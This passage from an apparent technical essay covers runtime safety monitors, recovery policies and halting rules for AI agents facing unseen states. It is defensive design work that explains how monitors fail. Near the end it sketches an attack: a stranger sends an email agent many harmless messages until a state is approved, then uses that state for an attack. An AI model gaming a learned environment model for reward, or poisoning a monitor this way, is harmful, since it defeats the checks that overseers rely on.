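Designers can also apply caution while the agent is still learning. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns only from a log, without acting in the real environment. One method is to learn a model of the environment from the log and let the agent practise inside it. The agent may then exploit places where the model wrongly predicts a high reward.

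In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained four neural networks to predict the next state, and labelled a state-action pair "unknown" if any two predictions differed by more than a threshold. In the practice environment, an unknown pair sends the agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. The agent therefore learns to stay where the logged data support the networks' predictions.

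An agent that scores well in this pessimistic environment should do at least as well in the real one, apart from the effect of small errors in the model. However, it may miss better behaviour that involves unknown actions. If the best policy would first take an unknown action after T steps, the possible loss is roughly γᵀ of the full range of scores, where each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. With γ = 0.99, that is 37% of the range after 100 steps but only 0.7% after 500.

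The results also depended on the behavior recorded in the log. A simulated one-legged robot scored 3,642 after learning from the log of a partly trained agent, but 2,354 after learning from a log of random actions. For a four-legged robot, the scores were 3,663 and 1,001. Kidambi and colleagues nevertheless got the best results at the time in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and log.

MOReL's HALT state exists only during training. A deployed agent doesn't stop when it enters an unknown state, so its designers still need a rule for what it does next. The method should make such states rarer, which helps whether the agent is meant to halt or continue. But if the agent still ends up in one, perhaps because of a slippery floor or an unfamiliar house, it will have had no useful practice there, because every simulated run that reached an unknown state ended at that point.

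Later researchers kept the basic idea but changed how strict it is. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL's sharp division between known and unknown with MOPO, which uses negative bonuses instead of ending the run. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes MOReL as the canonical method of its kind. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), unknown pairs also end the simulated run, but the final state gives a reward of zero rather than a heavy penalty.

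Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether agents need this pessimism. Their simplest example has two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the training data contains no plays on the other. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays the first. They instead train an agent against many plausible versions of the unknown machine, so that it learns to try that machine briefly before choosing between the two.

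Suppose the agent has 100 plays and uses 10 of them to test the unknown machine. If that machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent can expect about 90 wins, instead of 50 from the known machine. If it pays out only 10% of the time, the agent switches back and expects 46 wins, four fewer than without the test. On 33 benchmark datasets, the full method was about as good as the leading pessimistic ones and set new records on seven. It did best when the log came from a poor agent, which is when there is most to gain from doing something new.

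I would not apply this argument to irreversible harm, where a single bad trial can end the run. A robot can try an unfamiliar route to the fridge, but it should not experiment with leaving oil on a hot stove.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

Some dangerous situations require an agent to act rather than stop. On the porch, the robot should go back and switch off the stove. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) describes ReGuard, a guard for language-model agents that replaces a risky action with a safer one. It combines a monitor with a *recovery policy*, a separate rule that chooses actions solely to avoid failure.

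Both parts come from the same calculation. The designers define a margin ℓ that is positive while the system is safe and negative once it has failed. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is the smallest margin the agent will ever reach if it does its best from then on:

V = max over policies of ( min over time of ℓ )

A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. ReGuard estimates this value for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses another.

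One of the shopping tests shows why looking ahead matters. A cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove only five items before checkout. An unguarded language model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After the third removal, it could no longer meet the budget, because removing the two most expensive remaining items would still leave $50.99. A check on whether the next click breaks the budget would have missed this, since checkout was still two removals away. ReGuard kept the final total to $40.94.

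ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the unguarded small models succeeded with four or five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, so a capable general model may sometimes be enough. Eight carts are too few to show whether ReGuard or GPT-4o is better.

In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs when it chose every action. A version with access to the car's exact position reached it in 85.2%. Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard only as a guard for other models, and compared it with a detector that stopped the run when it predicted a crash. The detector had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation. A real car travelling at the simulated speed of 10 metres per second would keep moving after its software stopped choosing actions. No more runs reached the goal with the detector than with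 no guard.

One detector had learned only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often handed over control when a crash was already unavoidable. Adding a recovery policy therefore barely helped, even though one of the policies tested reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. ReGuard's monitor learns together with its recovery policy, so it can intervene while that policy can still prevent a crash.

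ReGuard can also advise a person instead of acting. When it advised a simulated driver, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. For a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre in these tests, so the results measure how well ReGuard persuaded the driver and don't test whether it can choose the right manoeuvre itself.

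The monitor overestimates its recovery policy. It approved 44% of the driving actions from which that policy would have failed to save the car. Training also needs a fixed safety requirement and a simulator that shows the consequences of bad actions.

None of these tests isolated unseen states. A learned recovery policy may be as unprepared for such a state as the agent it replaces. A hand-written policy can also be wrong, as when a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. Designers should therefore test the recovery policy from the situations in which it is likely to take over, including those missing from the ordinary log.

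### Asking someone who knows

An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to work out the right action alone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied when asking is enough to avoid irreparable mistakes. In their model, an agent faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's goal is to maximise the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Because these probabilities are multiplied, an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

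Their first theorem shows that, without further restrictions, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often over time is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where learning the right action in one tells the agent nothing about the right action in another. If there are many more regions than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but together they make a catastrophe nearly certain.

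The second theorem gives conditions under which asking works. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a known class of policies that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. There must also be *local generalisation*, meaning that what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe in the current one:

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two situations, π is the mentor's policy, μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and L limits how fast the danger can grow with distance. Under these conditions, the agent's overall chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The result is useful only if the mentor is almost always safe.

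The algorithm learns by asking the mentor occasional random questions, and it also asks whenever the situation is unfamiliar. To judge familiarity, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and it asks if that situation is too different from the current one. A list of seen states doesn't record which action the mentor chose in each state. For example, the robot may know the kitchen well from watching the mentor cook, but have no example of the mentor leaving the kitchen with the stove on.

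*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to agents whose actions permanently change what happens next. These agents must also do their job well, and nobody resets them after a mistake. Their average reward per step approaches the mentor's.

The paper says that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent would ask too many questions, since their number over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent would ask on about 3% of a million steps if n were one, and on about 53% if n were ten. With ten dimensions, it would need around 10²² steps before it asked on only one step in ten. Starting from a log of earlier behaviour could reduce the number of questions considerably, but the guarantee doesn't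 yet cover that case.

The theory also assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly and that the mentor answers at once. In the kitchen, the stove stays on while the robot waits, so an agent that asks for help also needs a safe way to wait.

The theorems do not require the mentor to be human, so a stronger AI system could take that role and answer within seconds. But the guarantee then depends on that system being almost always safe in the situations where the agent asks. These are the situations with the least data, and a stronger model trained on similar data may have the same weaknesses as the agent.

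### When many agents ask at once

A person who supervises several agents can answer only one at a time, so requests can pile up, as they did for Waymo in the San Francisco power cut. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack a piece of information. An agent can search existing records for it, ask the human they share, or work on other parts of its task. It can withdraw its question if it finds the answer before the human replies.

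An obvious way to run the queue is to give each question a priority score based on its own task. The researchers prove that no such score is always best. In their example, every delayed task costs something per period, and the human can answer one question per period:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
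| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A first, for an expected total loss of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, answering B first is better, at 7.36 instead of 7.65. A can search in the meantime and will probably find its answer, which leaves the human free for C.

One proposed policy estimates the extra cost of the delay that each pair of tasks causes by sharing one person. If both tasks need the human and have no other work left, this extra cost is the smaller of their two delay costs multiplied by the average wait for the human. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

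The harm from these delays rises steadily with time, which is more realistic for a late purchase order than for a lit stove. The robot on the porch may be able to wait nine minutes without harm, but waiting a tenth may destroy the kitchen. A queue for safety questions would need deadlines, and each agent would need an action to take if its deadline passes without an answer.

Another way to keep the queue short is to check that help is available before an agent starts. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated delivery robots using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German hospital. Every delivery needs staff to load and unload the robot. A dispatcher that forecast this work and tried to minimise delays still began 46% of robot deliveries when no transport worker was free. When deliveries were chosen at random, the share was 18%.

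The researchers then let a robot start only if idle workers could serve it. This halved calls to staff and slightly reduced delays, mostly because fewer robots went out. Calls about unseen states are less predictable than calls about loading, but the same check can still limit how many agents run at once. A household robot could similarly ask, before turning on the stove, whether the user will be free to answer for the next half hour.

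## Choosing a rule and revising it after deployment

When an agent meets an unseen state, continuing may cause harm, stopping loses work, and asking takes up someone's time. A designer who estimates how bad each of these would be, even roughly, can work out which response to use and which estimate matters most.

### Weighing harm against the cost of a stop

Suppose an agent has just entered an unseen state. Let p be the chance that continuing leads to harm of size L, and q the chance that halting leads to the same harm. A halt also costs c, which covers the lost work and the time someone spends restarting the agent. The expected loss is p × L from continuing and q × L + c from halting, so the agent should halt when:

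(p − q) × L > c

If halting is perfectly safe, q is zero and the agent should halt when p exceeds c/L, the break-even chance of harm. Suppose a stop costs €50. If the possible harm is a ruined hob worth €1,000, the break-even chance is 50/1,000, or 5%. If it is a house fire costing €1,000,000, the chance falls to 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

An alarm threshold implies how bad a stop is relative to a violation, even if nobody has worked out the ratio. Zolfagharian and colleagues tried thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% for SMARLA and found that 50% gave the best balance between false alarms and missed violations, though they advise designers to repeat the comparison for their own agent. If the response is a safe halt, 50% is right only when a stop is half as bad as a violation, and for the hob the threshold should be 5%.

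In Wang and colleagues' halting tests, raising ProbGuard's threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost 3.8 completed runs for each unsafe run it prevented. The higher threshold is therefore worthwhile only if one unsafe run is at least as bad as losing 3.8 completed runs.

### Chow's rule for classifiers

The same comparison gives the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow's work in 1957, although researchers usually cite Chow's 1970 paper. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, the classifier should decline whenever its most probable answer has more than a c chance of being wrong. This is the halting rule with L = 1 and q = 0.

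With c = 0.2, a yes-or-no classifier answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and declines in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability is on. A rough estimate can therefore be enough for an unseen state. If the break-even chance is 5% and every plausible estimate of p is between 20% and 60%, the designer already knows that the agent should halt.

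Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A monitor's estimates are probably least accurate in unseen states, so a designer might similarly use a stricter threshold for unseen states where the stove is on.

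A classifier can also be confident about something it has never encountered. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity*, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7, from *novelty*, such as a letter shown to a classifier that knows only digits. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, but an unseen state is a case of novelty.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the rule to both. They assume that a share π of inputs comes from a new source and the rest from the familiar one. The classifier should decline when:

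r + D × π/(1 − π) × g > c

Here r is the expected loss from answering if the input is from the familiar source, and c is the loss from declining it. D is how much worse it is to answer than to decline if the input is from the new source, and g is how many times more often the new source produces this input than the familiar one does. If π is zero, the middle term disappears and Chow's rule remains. With r = 10, D = 200, π = 1% and c = 50, the classifier should decline once g exceeds about 20.

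If the familiar source can never produce an input, g is infinite and the classifier always declines. A strict halt policy treats every unseen state as if g were infinite. But a Good-Turing estimate above zero means that ordinary conditions also produce states missing from the log, and g is finite for those states. Franc and colleagues assume that both sources are known, but the designer can't calculate g from the log because it contains nothing from the new source.

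Their result still suggests that a monitor should combine its risk forecast with a measure of novelty rather than use either alone. In a test on artificial data, they required each method to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of new ones. The combined score had an error rate of 13.3% on the familiar inputs it accepted. Of three methods that used a single score, the best had an error rate of 14.3% and one couldn't meet the requirements. Designers who can't quantify harm can also use limits like these.

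### How many harmless encounters justify continuing

The probability p is the hardest number to estimate, because no logged episode passed through the state. One source of evidence is how often the agent has continued through other unseen states without harm. If each encounter independently has probability p of ending in harm, the probability that n encounters are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n harmless encounters put the 95% upper limit on p at about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

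The upper limit falls to the hob's break-even chance of 5% after about 60 harmless encounters, and to the house fire's break-even chance after about 60,000.

Such encounters are scarce because a state is no longer unseen once engineers add it to the list, so each state can supply only one first encounter. At 0.3 new states per episode, the robot would need about 200 episodes to collect 60 encounters and 200,000 to collect 60,000. At 0.001 new states per episode, even 60 encounters would take 60,000 episodes. A halt policy also ends each episode before anyone can find out what continuing would have done, so that evidence has to come from a simulator or from closely supervised runs.

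The 60 encounters may also involve 60 different states, so pooling them assumes that unseen states resemble one another. Suppose the robot meets 100 kinds of unseen state equally often, and 98 are harmless while two always lead to harm. The average risk is 2%, and 60 encounters have a 30% chance of all being harmless. For the hob, always continuing costs €20 per encounter on average and always halting costs €50, so continuing is the better blanket rule. But a designer who could recognise the two dangerous kinds and halt only there would lose an average of €1 per encounter. For the house fire, always continuing would cost an average of €20,000 per encounter.

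Grouping similar encounters together helps, but it leaves less data in each group. If the stove was off in 55 of the 60 harmless encounters and on in the other five, the upper limits are about 5.3% with the stove off and 45% with it on. Neither limit is low enough to justify continuing, even for the hob.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that an upper limit is often the wrong number for a decision. The expected loss is proportional to p, so the designer should use the average of p's possible values, weighted by their plausibility. In one of their examples, 167 patients received a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see in medical images, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, but the old contrast agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Starting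 from the belief that the new one was probably similar, they calculated an average risk of 0.022%.

This average depends heavily on the starting belief. A designer who starts by considering all values of p equally plausible gets an average of 1/(n + 2) after n harmless encounters. That reaches 5% after 18 encounters and 0.005% after about 20,000, a third as many as the rule of three requires. Suppose two designers both start from an average risk of 1%, but one gives this belief the weight of 100 encounters and the other the weight of ten. To reach the 0.005% needed for the house fire, the more confident designer needs 19,900 harmless encounters and the other needs 1,990. Designers should therefore write down their starting belief and check whether another reasonable one would change the decision.

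Using an upper limit for p can overestimate it, which is a problem when halting is dangerous because the agent then stops where continuing would be safer. Winkler and colleagues show a similar effect in the case of a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The baby's estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when they used the rule of three's upper limit for the false positive rate, and 5.3% when they used the average rate.

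### When halting is dangerous or mistakes are reversible

If q is above zero, the break-even chance becomes q + c/L. Suppose a car that stops in a motorway lane has a 2% chance of causing a crash that costs €1,000,000. If the lost trip costs €50 (c), the break-even chance rises from 0.005% to 2.005%. The cost of the lost trip hardly matters here, so engineers should concentrate on measuring q. Accidents and fleet stoppages have shown that q can be far from zero.

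With more than two possible responses, the designer can calculate the expected loss of each and choose the lowest. These are invented figures for the robot on the porch, with the harm set at €10,000:

| Response | Chance of harm | Other cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on the porch | 60% | €50 | €6,050 |
| Continue the errand | 5% | €0 | €500 |
| Ask the user and wait | 3% | €5 | €305 |
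| Go back and switch off the stove | 1% | €20 | €120 |

Comparing only halting and continuing would favour continuing, although going back to the stove is much better than either.

Being able to undo a mistake lowers L. Suppose an agent may delete a file worth €1,000, and a backup restores it 95% of the time at a cost of €20. The average harm from a deletion is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000, or €69. If a stop still costs €50, the break-even chance rises from 5% to 72%. For a file worth €1,000,000, the break-even chance would be only 0.1%, because the backup fails 5% of the time. The calculation also assumes that someone notices the deletion while the backup still exists.

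### A graded rule for runs of unseen states

Unseen states often come in runs, and the later ones deserve a stronger response because a run is evidence that conditions have changed. The risks don't add up over the run, since harm that the agent has already escaped is irrelevant to its next decision.

Suppose 1% of episodes take place in a changed environment, where 10% of steps lead to a new unseen state and continuing from one ends in harm 20% of the time. In ordinary episodes, the figures are 0.5% and 1%. Each unseen state then multiplies the odds that the environment has changed by 10/0.5, or 20. If an episode begins with several unseen states in a row, the chances are:

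| Unseen states so far | Chance that the environment has changed | Chance of harm from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% |
| 3 | 99% | 20% |

With a break-even chance of 5%, the agent should continue after one unseen state but not after two. If 20 familiar steps follow the first unseen state, the chance that the environment has changed falls below 3%, so an isolated unseen state soon has little effect on the decision. The calculation treats each unseen state as separate evidence, so ten steps in the same unseen state should count as a single encounter. The designer should also limit how long the agent may stay there.

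A graded rule based on these figures could look like this:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| One isolated unseen state, and the agent can undo its next action | Continue and log the encounter |
| One isolated unseen state, and the agent can't undo its next action | Ask before acting |
| A second unseen state within 20 steps | Ask, and wait in a safe way |
| A third unseen state, or no answer in time | Switch to a tested recovery policy |
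| No recovery policy is available | Stop, if stopping is safer than continuing |

An action may be reversible only for a while, so the robot's deadline for an answer must leave it enough time to get back to the stove.

The severity of the harm also determines where in this table the agent should start. If the robot could cause the €1,000,000 fire, a 4.2% chance of harm is over 800 times the break-even chance, so even one unseen state should trigger the recovery policy. Wang and colleagues' ProbGuard would allow such a rule, since each deployer can choose whether an alarm halts the agent, alerts a person or steers the agent back to safety.

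### Adding states to the list

Each encounter with an unseen state can improve the monitor if engineers record the concrete situation as well as the abstract state, because an abstract state can lose its meaning. SMARLA, for example, groups situations by the agent's Q-values. If engineers retrain the agent, its Q-values change and the old list of known abstract states no longer applies, even to states that the agent visited thousands of times. Engineers can run the saved situations through the new network to build a new list, although the episodes may now continue differently.

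The record should also include the agent's response and what happened afterwards. If the agent halted, engineers should label the outcome of continuing "unknown". Suppose the agent halts in 60 of 100 encounters, continues in the other 40 and causes harm in four. The observed risk of continuing is 4/40, or 10%. Counting the halted encounters as harmless would reduce it to 4%. Even 10% may be too low if the monitor halted the agent in the most dangerous situations. Engineers also have to wait long enough before labelling an encounter harmless, since some harm is delayed. For example, a pot may boil dry long after a robot has left the kitchen.

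Examples of harm will usually be rare. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest collecting more unsafe episodes from the late stages of the agent's training, when it already behaves much as it will after deployment.

Adding a state to the list too early can make the monitor more dangerous. If a state leads to harm on 30% of visits, the first visit has a 70% chance of being harmless. If engineers add the state after one harmless visit and refit a Markov chain with plain frequencies, the chain will forecast no risk from that state unless the next state in the log has some risk. A halt policy will no longer react to the state either, because it is now on the list.

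Refitting SMARLA's random forest has a similar effect. A state that occurs in only one of more than 2,000 episodes then counts as known, even though it will hardly affect the forecast.

A new state should therefore stay provisional, and the agent should respond to it as if it were unseen, until there is enough evidence. For the hob, the rule of three would require about 60 harmless visits to that state. A precise forecast takes many more. By the formula Wang and colleagues use, a state in a six-state chain needs about 1,300 visits for a forecast within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, if it has two equally likely next states and errors don't grow along the way.

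The visits also have to be independent. Otherwise a stranger could send an email agent 60 harmless messages that all produce the same odd state, wait for engineers to approve the state, and then use it for an attack.

Engineers with a simulator don't have to wait for these visits to happen by chance. Skurka and colleagues refit their monitor in rounds, and after each one they calculate the lowest and highest risk that the model allows for a set of test runs. Where the gap is too wide, they simulate more runs from that part of the system. In one version of their task with two robots, this produced an equally good monitor while exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference in a task about landing planes.

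After refitting the monitor, engineers should test it on scenarios they haven't used before and keep the previous version in case the new one performs worse.

### Models that update while the agent runs

ProbGuard's model stays fixed after deployment, because Wang and colleagues collect all its data beforehand. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that keeps learning. It records every state, action and next state while the agent works, and updates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. A program then recalculates figures such as the agent's chance of success and the expected number of steps to completion. If one of these crosses a threshold, the monitor can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

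Koohestani demonstrated the idea on RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Such a monitor could detect some changes that a check for unseen states misses. For example, if the agent kept returning to the same states, the expected number of steps would rise even though every state had appeared in the training data.

AgentGuard doesn't solve the problem of unseen states, however. Developers define its states by hand, and Koohestani specifies no minimum number of visits before the monitor relies on a probability. After the agent visits a state and acts there once, the observed frequency of the outcome is 100%. One harmless visit could therefore make a hazardous state look safe before any engineer has reviewed it.

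Continuous updating also requires deciding how quickly to forget old data. If the log holds 1,000 minutes on a dry floor, adding 100 minutes on a waxed one lowers the robot's average chance of getting back to the kitchen only from 50% to 46% per minute, although the true chance is now 10%. An average over the last 100 minutes would show the change, but a record that short has a 90% chance of missing a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 minutes. As a compromise, Skurka and colleagues give old data less weight when new frequencies fall outside the range that the model currently allows.

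None of this work shows how retraining SMARLA with newly seen states would affect its predictions, a question Zolfagharian and colleagues left open and don't appear to have published an answer to since. Skurka and colleagues come closest, but they assume the full list of states is known from the start. Koohestani's demonstration doesn't measure how many violations the updated model would miss.

An experiment on existing data could settle much of it. Researchers could remove 100 of the cart's 1,659 abstract states from SMARLA's list, then restore them with data from one, ten or 100 episodes each. After each refit, they could count the missed violations in the same 1,000 test episodes, once with the restored states treated as known and once with the agent still responding to them as unseen. Zolfagharian and colleagues have put their data and a prototype of the monitor online, so other researchers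 could run this test.
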